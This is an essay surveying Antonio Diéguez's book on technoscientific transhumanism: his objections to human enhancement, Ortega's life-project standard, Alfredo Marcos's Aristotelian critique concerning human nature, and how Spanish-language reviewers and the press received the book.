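According to Gutierro Carrasco, Diéguez thinks that we should always keep one trait, the capacity to understand and evaluate moral norms. This capacity isn't a human essence in the sense he rejects, because newborn babies lack it and are still human, and a posthuman might have it without being human. Diéguez can say that he protects it because it is valuable, whether or not it defines us.

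Diéguez still holds that technology must never remove one thing, our capacity to evaluate norms, and a transhumanist can fairly ask why he protects only that. The best answer is that people need this capacity to judge every later change. Diéguez told Catalán that our criteria for enhancement should stay open to revision, and people who could no longer evaluate norms couldn't revise those criteria. This also gives him an objection to some kinds of moral enhancement. A drug that made people obedient might reduce crime, but it would damage the capacity he most wants to keep.

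### The social objections

Diéguez thinks it is more productive to ask how enhancement would affect society. He begins by noting that people struggle to agree on which traits are better, as the deaf couple's case showed. People could also pursue seemingly shared goals, such as greater intelligence and longer life, in very different ways, with different side effects.

Enhancements can also conflict with one another. The brain already uses about 20% of the calories we eat, and a more powerful one would probably need more. If everyone could learn to play the piano like a master in five minutes, people might stop enjoying music as a subtle art. Diéguez is surest about the conflict between endless life and parenthood. If nobody died and every couple had two children, the population would grow by the same number of people every generation.

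Diéguez told Catalán that inequality is the main objection, because rich people could turn their economic advantages into biological ones that their children might inherit. Transhumanists reply that enhancements will become cheap, as mobile phones did, and Diéguez answers that an elite would still have a head start. The comparison with phones is also poor because people who wait can later buy the same phone, while a germline edit that becomes affordable after a child is born comes too late for that child.

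Savulescu argues that enhancement could make people more equal by raising the least gifted, but that would depend on who got it first. In the article on gene editing, Diéguez objects to wide access as well, because millions of couples could change humanity's gene pool in ways that might be unwise and irreversible. He has reason to worry about both inequality and changes to the gene pool, but making access fairer will make such changes more likely.

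Defenders of "liberal eugenics" think that parents will choose what is best for their children if the state doesn't interfere. The philosopher Robert Nozick called a market in such choices a "genetic supermarket". In the article on Ortega, Diéguez calls this view very optimistic. He expects fashion and social pressure to influence parents, who might choose traits that suit their children for war or sport, or that help them tolerate toxins in their food. In the article on synthetic biology, he adds that many free choices could still produce the kind of population that the old eugenicists wanted.

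Diéguez also takes from Habermas the worry that people might feel less free to make their own lives if they knew someone else had designed them. This seems much more serious for some traits than for others. A strong immune system leaves a child free to become almost anything, but a child designed to be a swimmer will know what the parents hoped for.

Finally, Diéguez asks who will control the research. Scientists often propose to regulate themselves, but private companies pay for much of synthetic biology, so self-regulation could mean regulation by those companies. A company that spends more on safety may lose business to a less scrupulous competitor. He also notices that enthusiasts tend to say no government can stop these technologies, while promising that we'll be able to control all their effects.

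### Regulation instead of prohibition

Despite these objections, Diéguez still prefers regulation to a ban, which he expects to be less effective. A ban on all enhancement would rule out changes that hardly anyone opposes, such as relief from the ailments of old age. A ban on everything except therapy would depend on the line between therapy and enhancement, which he considers blurred.

In the 2020 article, Diéguez discusses He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, but Diéguez observes that they objected less to the idea of enhancement than to the haste and lack of safety. Leading researchers then asked for a moratorium, not a permanent ban, on germline editing that leads to births.

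Diéguez also cites official bodies that were cautiously open to heritable gene editing. In 2017 the US National Academies accepted trials for treatment only, under strict conditions. A year later, Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics did not rule out enhancement, provided that it served the future person's welfare and was consistent with social justice.

Diéguez wants to judge enhancements case by case. In the article on synthetic biology, he says we need to examine the motives and ends behind a technology as well as weigh its costs against its benefits. This requires some way to tell good ends from bad ones, which he looks for in Ortega.

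### Ortega's standard

Ortega published *Meditación de la técnica* ("Meditation on Technology") as twelve newspaper articles in 1935. He defines technology as the reform that people impose on nature to satisfy their needs. By reforming nature they build a "supernature", an artificial world laid over the natural one, and this is where they really live.

Ortega doesn't think people use technology mainly to survive, since instinct would be enough for that. They want to live well, and what counts as living well depends on their life project, or what they set out to be. He compares the English gentleman, who creates technology, with the Spanish hidalgo, a minor nobleman who prefers to minimize his needs. Technology can serve either project but can't determine which one a person should choose.

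Some of Ortega's remarks sound transhumanist, such as his claims that man has no nature, only history, and is infinitely plastic. But Diéguez, following the Ortega scholar José Lasaga, points out that Ortega also calls the past a limit on what we can become. On this reading, earlier attempts to live well, and the suffering they caused, should guide what we attempt next. In a review for *Anuario Filosófico*, Pérez-Ilzarbe (2018) says that chapter 4 takes from Ortega some criteria for what we can "reasonably wish to be".

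Ortega also describes a "crisis of desires", in which technology gives people so many possibilities that they no longer know what to want, so they copy the wishes of others. His example is the newly rich man who buys a car, a player piano and a phonograph because everyone else wants them. Diéguez suspects something similar in people who long to navigate by echolocation like bats or to feed by photosynthesis. He wants to ask why anyone desires such changes before asking whether they are safe.

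Diéguez also argues that turning ourselves into posthumans would reverse the purpose of technology by adapting us to our surroundings instead of our surroundings to us. But this argument would also count against vaccines, which change the body and not the virus, and Diéguez has no objection to vaccines, prostheses or pacemakers. He is more convincing when he says that technology exists for human well-being, and that ending humanity is a strange way to pursue it. As far as Diéguez knows, Ortega himself never considered using technology to produce human beings.

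### A memory drug

If a retired teacher with a fading memory takes a safe drug to improve it because she wants to finish a book, her use of the drug clearly meets the life-project standard. The drug restores or slightly raises an ordinary human capacity, and it serves an end that she chose. Diéguez himself mentions better memory in old age as an enhancement that most people would welcome.

A student might take the same drug because everyone in his class does. He may have a real project that needs a better memory, or he may be like Ortega's newly rich man. Applying the standard requires knowing which is true. The student may not know himself, and a regulator certainly won't, so no law could sensibly allow the drug only to people with authentic desires.

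It is also unclear from the standard how much memory is too much. Diéguez borrows a distinction from the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who approves of moderate enhancement, up to or near the levels people can already reach, and opposes radical enhancement far beyond them. In his example, Diéguez counts a few extra IQ points as moderate and a thousandfold increase in intelligence as radical. He admits that nobody knows where to put the boundary.

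If parents edited an embryo to produce the same improvement, the standard would be harder to apply, because the child wouldn't have a life project yet. In the 2014 article on Ortega, Diéguez accepts germline changes that remove genes for diseases so severe that they make a minimally satisfactory life impossible. Removing those genes would benefit almost any life project. He is more cautious about changes meant to improve people. A good memory would also be useful for most projects, so it is easier to justify than a particular height or skin colour. But the standard can't be used to decide whether other families should have the same opportunity. That requires a theory of justice, which Ortega's idea of a life project doesn't provide.

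### Endless life and longer life

Diéguez doubts that an endless life would be worth wanting, even apart from his doubts about mind uploading. In chapter 5, as Gutierro Carrasco reports, he argues that people would eventually run out of new experiences, such as reading *Don Quixote*, hearing *La Traviata* or seeing the Scottish Highlands for the first time. He also argues that they would probably become less creative, because once they had seen everything they would have little reason to look for new connections, and the memory of past failures would discourage them from taking risks.

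The argument depends on how well people would remember. Someone who last read *Don Quixote* three hundred years ago might find it almost new, and other people would keep writing new books. The memory drug would make the problem worse. Still, forgetting enough to stay curious forever might mean losing touch with one's earlier self, which would make it less clear that the same person was living on.

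By 2025 Diéguez saw little practical point in this debate, because he didn't think immortality was possible. He told Catalán that very few people would want to live indefinitely, although almost nobody of any age wants to die soon. He noticed that these attitudes conflict, because a person who never wants to die soon, and always gets that wish, will live forever.

Diéguez finds a moderate increase in longevity desirable, as long as people stay in good physical and mental condition, because it would help them complete a meaningful life project. He has in mind several extra decades, gained mainly by slowing ageing or partly reversing it. He doesn't promise that the extra decades would make people happier, since that would depend on what they did with the time and on the conditions they had to live in.

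## How was the book received in the Spanish-speaking world?

Most academic reviewers liked the book and praised its balance and documentation. Those who complained mostly wanted more philosophy. Reviewers disagreed about whether Diéguez could do without a concept of human nature, and Alfredo Marcos, a professor at the University of Valladolid, devoted an article to arguing against him on that point.

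### The journal reviews

Labrador Montero's 2018 review in *Arbor* was among the most favourable. He thinks critics of transhumanism have often used insults and stale arguments to avoid a serious debate, and values the book because Diéguez looks for unjustified assumptions on both sides. He calls the conclusions prudent but not conservative and finds no fault with them.

Pérez-Ilzarbe, in *Anuario Filosófico*, praises the book's documentation and calm tone, and thinks it could serve as the basic reading for a specialised course. Her one reservation is that chapters 2 and 3 read somewhat like a mosaic, because Diéguez moves between personal identity, consciousness, eugenics, the meaning of death and many other subjects. She attributes this to the topic itself rather than to Diéguez.

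Gutierro Carrasco spends nearly all of his review in *Oxímora* on summary, and ends by calling the book a first approach that questions supporters and opponents alike. Serra Olivero, in the Argentine journal *Tábano*, says more bluntly that Diéguez was writing for the general public more than for academics and so didn't go deeply into some subjects, though he accepts that doing so would have taken many more pages. Moreno Varilla (2019), in *Argumentos de Razón Técnica*, likes the book's accessibility and calls the analysis sincere and bold.

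Some reviewers place Diéguez further from the middle than he places himself. Serra Olivero describes his perspective as bioconservative, a word transhumanists use for people who want human beings to stay as they are. The label is odd, since Diéguez accepts some genetic enhancement and Serra Olivero himself calls the book's criticism moderate. In the 2020 article, Diéguez rejects the choice between transhumanists and bioconservatives as a false dichotomy and complains that "bioconservative" covers everyone from the religious right to ecosocialists.

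Moreno Varilla, by contrast, supports enhancement more strongly than Diéguez does. He counts diets, education and even keeping up with the news as enhancement techniques. He also thinks human beings have a moral obligation to keep reinventing themselves, whereas Diéguez doubts that enhancement is a duty.

Echeverría reviewed the book in 2021 for *Revista de Estudios Orteguianos*, a journal devoted to Ortega. He says that Spanish-speaking philosophers received it very well, and he credits this to Diéguez's deep knowledge of the subject. He is most interested in the chapter on Ortega. He reports that Diéguez finds the German philosopher Martin Heidegger's attitude to technology nostalgic and prefers Ortega, who accepts that human beings are technical creatures. Echeverría also highlights the link Ortega draws between technology and *ensimismamiento*, the capacity to withdraw into oneself. He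 thinks that transhumanists do nothing to defend this inner life.

Cascales Tornel, in the Mexican journal *Tópicos*, agrees that the Ortega chapter is the most original part of the book, but she finds it different in tone from the other chapters and poorly connected to them. This criticism also applies to the book's argument. Diéguez needs Ortega to supply the standard for judging enhancements, so a reader would expect him to use that standard in the chapter on biomedical enhancement.

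### Marcos's Aristotelian objection

Marcos (2018), in *Bases filosóficas para una crítica al transhumanismo*, calls Diéguez's account of transhumanism enlightening, informed and fair. He also agrees that we should judge technologies for changing people one at a time, instead of accepting or rejecting them all together. But judging case by case requires a criterion, and Marcos thinks Diéguez has rejected the best one and replaced it with one that doesn't work.

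Diéguez turns instead to Ortega. Marcos finds Ortega's philosophy of technology original and suggestive but "ultimately inoperative", because Ortega holds that man has no nature, only history. Suppose a man who has set out to live as a hermit wants to take a safe drug that would remove his need for company. The drug serves his life project, so Diéguez can object only if he suspects that the man copied his desire from someone else. An Aristotelian who thinks that human beings are social animals can say that the hermit would lose something good, even if he never missed it.

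Marcos also thinks that Diéguez rejects the wrong concept of human nature. He calls the concept Diéguez rejects Platonic, which suggests a timeless form that all human beings share, whatever happens to actual people. Evolutionary biology gives good reasons to reject that idea. Aristotle, by contrast, located a thing's nature inside the thing, as the source of its activity and change.

Caro Plaza (2023), in *Valor metafísico de la naturaleza humana en Rosmini y Stein*, retraces how Marcos gets to his own concept:

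1. Marcos declines to equate human nature with the human species, because biologists sometimes use "species" to mean a population of particular individuals.
2. He also rejects an essence that is universal, timeless and separate from history and evolution.
3. This leaves a nature made up of real, physical and changing elements.
4. We can form a concept of this nature, though never a complete one, and in doing so we begin to find indications of how we ought to act.

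Marcos (2010) had already described this nature in *Filosofía de la naturaleza humana*, which presents human beings as animal, social and rational, with all of these aspects united in each person. On this view, a treatment that made someone cleverer but unable to live with other people would be a poor enhancement. Marcos also points out that John Locke denied that we have innate ideas but still began his political philosophy from the claim that we are all free and equal by nature. So a philosopher can reject innate ideas and keep the idea of human nature.

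As Echeverría notes, these assumptions are very different from Fukuyama's. Diéguez's argument against fixed essences may refute Fukuyama and still leave Marcos untouched.

But Marcos's view has a problem too, because if human nature can change, it isn't obvious why its present state should guide us. Suppose parents chose embryos for many generations in a way that made people less sociable. If human nature became less social as a result, the hermit's drug would become harmless, and the criterion would have changed along with the thing it was supposed to judge. If it didn't, something in human nature was fixed all along, and Marcos is closer to essentialism than he wants to be.

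Caro Plaza sides with Marcos but still feels this pressure. He argues that the accidental features of human beings can't provide an objective rule of conduct, so we need to know what is essential to them. To reconcile this with evolution, he suggests that evolution has reached certain peaks, such as the free and personal self, which we can treat as more or less fixed. Diéguez could easily reply that evolutionary biologists don't normally speak of peaks in this sense.

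### Cascales Tornel's charges

Cascales Tornel concedes Diéguez's point that an appeal to human nature begs the question against transhumanists. But she thinks he cuts the discussion short where it matters most, since many people base human dignity on that nature. She asks what could justify any limit on what transhumanists want if human nature doesn't exist, and she suspects that Diéguez avoids the question because it's hard.

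She notes that Diéguez returns to the question in chapter 4, where he follows Ortega in treating nature as the absolute past of history, something man cannot change. She says this is where she most misses a fuller treatment, and she has a point. Gene editing would let people change what they inherit from the past, so Diéguez needs to explain whether we can't change our nature or merely shouldn't.

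She thinks that Ortega alone can't explain why human beings are as they are and that Diéguez should have added a chapter on other thinkers. She finds his criticisms of transhumanism's assumptions and social consequences apt, but concludes that they don't put transhumanists in any real difficulty.

That last charge is too harsh. Kurzweil, for one, has to explain why computing power should keep growing exponentially for as long as he needs it to. A deeper theory of human nature might trouble transhumanists even less, because they would reject its starting point, as Cascales Tornel concedes. She is right that someone who only wants a few more healthy decades could read the whole book without discomfort, but Diéguez wants those decades too.

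### What Diéguez has answered

In 2018 Diéguez published the essay *Antropotécnica y naturaleza humana* in a volume honouring the philosopher Javier San Martín. In the 2020 article, he cites that essay and Marcos's article in a list of works on whether a concept of human nature compatible with science can support moral conclusions. He says there are reasons to doubt that it can, but that the debate is far from closed. He doesn't go through Marcos's objections one by one.

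Some of what he says there does bear on them. Philosophers in the Aristotelian tradition have long defined man as the rational animal, and Diéguez replies that great apes solve some problems by drawing inferences much as we do. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks reason separates us absolutely from other animals, but it doesn't weaken the claim that reasoning is part of a good human life, which could be true even if chimpanzees reason too.

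In the conference paper *Transhumanismo y naturaleza humana*, Diéguez comes closer to the point, though he doesn't mention Marcos. He accepts that evolutionary biology allows for one kind of human nature, a cluster of traits that tend to reinforce one another because of underlying mechanisms. He argues that because evolution can change any of these traits, people may change them too, provided the change is desirable, harms nobody else and respects individual freedom.

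So Diéguez and Marcos are closer than they first appear. Both reject a timeless essence and can accept a human nature that changes. Diéguez shows that such a nature can't support absolute prohibitions, but Marcos doesn't need any, because he too wants to judge case by case. He needs only reasons for or against a particular change. The cluster theory provides one, because if our traits hold each other up, altering one may damage the rest. This is only a reason for caution, though, and better engineering could weaken it.

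Diéguez has a better answer to Cascales Tornel's point about dignity. In the 2020 article he discusses UNESCO's 1997 declaration, which connects the human genome with the recognition of human dignity. He finds the concept of dignity vague and not very helpful, but he argues that gene editing could promote dignity as long as nobody treats the edited person as a mere instrument and the change helps that person live more autonomously.

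Diéguez cites the German Ethics Council, whose members unanimously denied that the human germline is categorically inviolable. They reasoned that dignity belongs to persons, not to a germline, which natural processes and human actions constantly alter. He also takes from the council the point that, if the technology were safe, not using it could sometimes violate a person's dignity. He has now made this argument at reasonable length, even if he cut it short in the book.

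Her question about limits is harder, and he asks almost the same thing in that article. His answer is mostly about procedure. He wants a long, calm public debate, and he would apply the technologies where they bring improvements in a clear and widely agreed sense. Agreement would make the rules legitimate, but people need reasons to agree on one rule rather than another, and Marcos and Cascales Tornel were asking for those reasons.

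Diéguez does have one such reason, his view that we must keep the capacity to understand and evaluate moral norms. There he uses a human trait to judge proposed changes, much as Marcos recommends. Even if Diéguez values the trait for its own sake, Marcos could ask how he knows it's so valuable for beings like us.

### The book in later scholarship

In *La religión del transhumanismo*, published in the journal *Éndoxa*, Quevedo Martín (2023) borrows the book's division of transhumanists and renames the technoscientific branches. He places Kurzweil, the early Moravec and Chalmers among the "singularists", and Savulescu and the anti-ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey among the defenders of bio-enhancement. Like Diéguez, he sets aside the posthumanism of Foucault and Derrida. He adopts the division "for the moment", as a way into a varied movement, which is probably its best use.

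His borrowed version, however, leaves out Diéguez's careful distinction between people who want moderate improvements and people who want a new species. He describes both branches as wanting to bring evolution to its culmination.

Quevedo Martín also takes up the phrase "project of lay salvation". Diéguez mainly uses the resemblance to religion to explain why transhumanism is attractive, but Quevedo Martín goes further and argues that transhumanism continues older hermetic and millenarian currents (millenarian movements expected an imminent paradise on earth). This historical claim needs evidence about who influenced whom. He is careful about this, and criticizes the historian David Noble for tracing nearly all Western technology to a single religious tradition. Diéguez's label "transhumanismo tecnocientífico" also appears in the title of Quevedo Martín's doctoral thesis at the Complutense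 University of Madrid, *Consideraciones filosóficas a propósito del transhumanismo tecnocientífico* (2024).

Marcos had criticized the book, but he and Pérez Marcos still recommend it as an introduction to the subject in *Caverna 2.0. Las raíces dualistas del transhumanismo* (2019), where they develop their Aristotelian alternative. They argue that transhumanism looks futuristic but comes from old dualist ideas. Diéguez agrees at least on this point, having written in 2020 that transhumanists had secularised the ancient Gnostic idea that the body is something to escape from.

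### The second book

Reviewers returned to the 2017 book after Diéguez published *Cuerpos inadecuados* in 2021. Echeverría, who reviewed the two together, sees no break between them. He recommends both for their precision and their Ortegan humanism, and finds the second unified even though Diéguez assembled it from recent articles. *Transhumanismo tecnocientífico*, a 2023 review in the Colombian journal *Civilizar*, contrasts the books more, describing the first as influential among Spanish-speaking readers but mainly expository, and the second as a fuller statement of Diéguez's own proposals.

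Diéguez reused parts of the 2020 article in the second book and made at least one passage firmer. In both, he says that people will have to choose between working for the human and working for the posthuman. In the article he thought it highly probable that the two would at some point exclude each other, but in the book, as Echeverría quotes it, he says that they will. This change puts more distance between him and radical transhumanists, but it isn't the deeper account of human nature that Cascales Tornel had hoped to find in Diéguez's later work.

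### The press

The dispute about Aristotle and Ortega was less suited to newspapers. Cobos (2019) interviewed Diéguez for *Diario Córdoba* after he had spoken in the city with the economist Enrique Benítez. The Brazilian institute IHU republished the interview in Portuguese six days later. Cobos began by asking whether enhancing people with technology was like what we already do to food. Diéguez said it was not exactly the same, because transhumanists want to apply biotechnology and artificial intelligence to the human being itself. It's a good opening question because it addresses what is supposed to be new about transhumanism.

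Catalán interviewed Diéguez for *Telos*, the magazine of the Fundación Telefónica, eight years after the book came out. She says the book attacks charlatanry, dismisses eternal life as science fiction and is open to a longer, enhanced life, which she says we must regulate and make available to everyone. She aims the charge of charlatanry at people in the technology industry who hide their economic interests behind talk of the future. This is closer to Diéguez's chapter on the business of promises than to his introduction, where he aimed the charge at New Age discourse.

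She also lists artificial intelligence among the means of enhancing human life, but leaves out the book's proposal to give up general AI permanently. Her headline and opening summary don't mention Ortega or human nature. They state that Diéguez accepts "ethically acceptable" enhancements, but don't explain how he decides which ones are acceptable.
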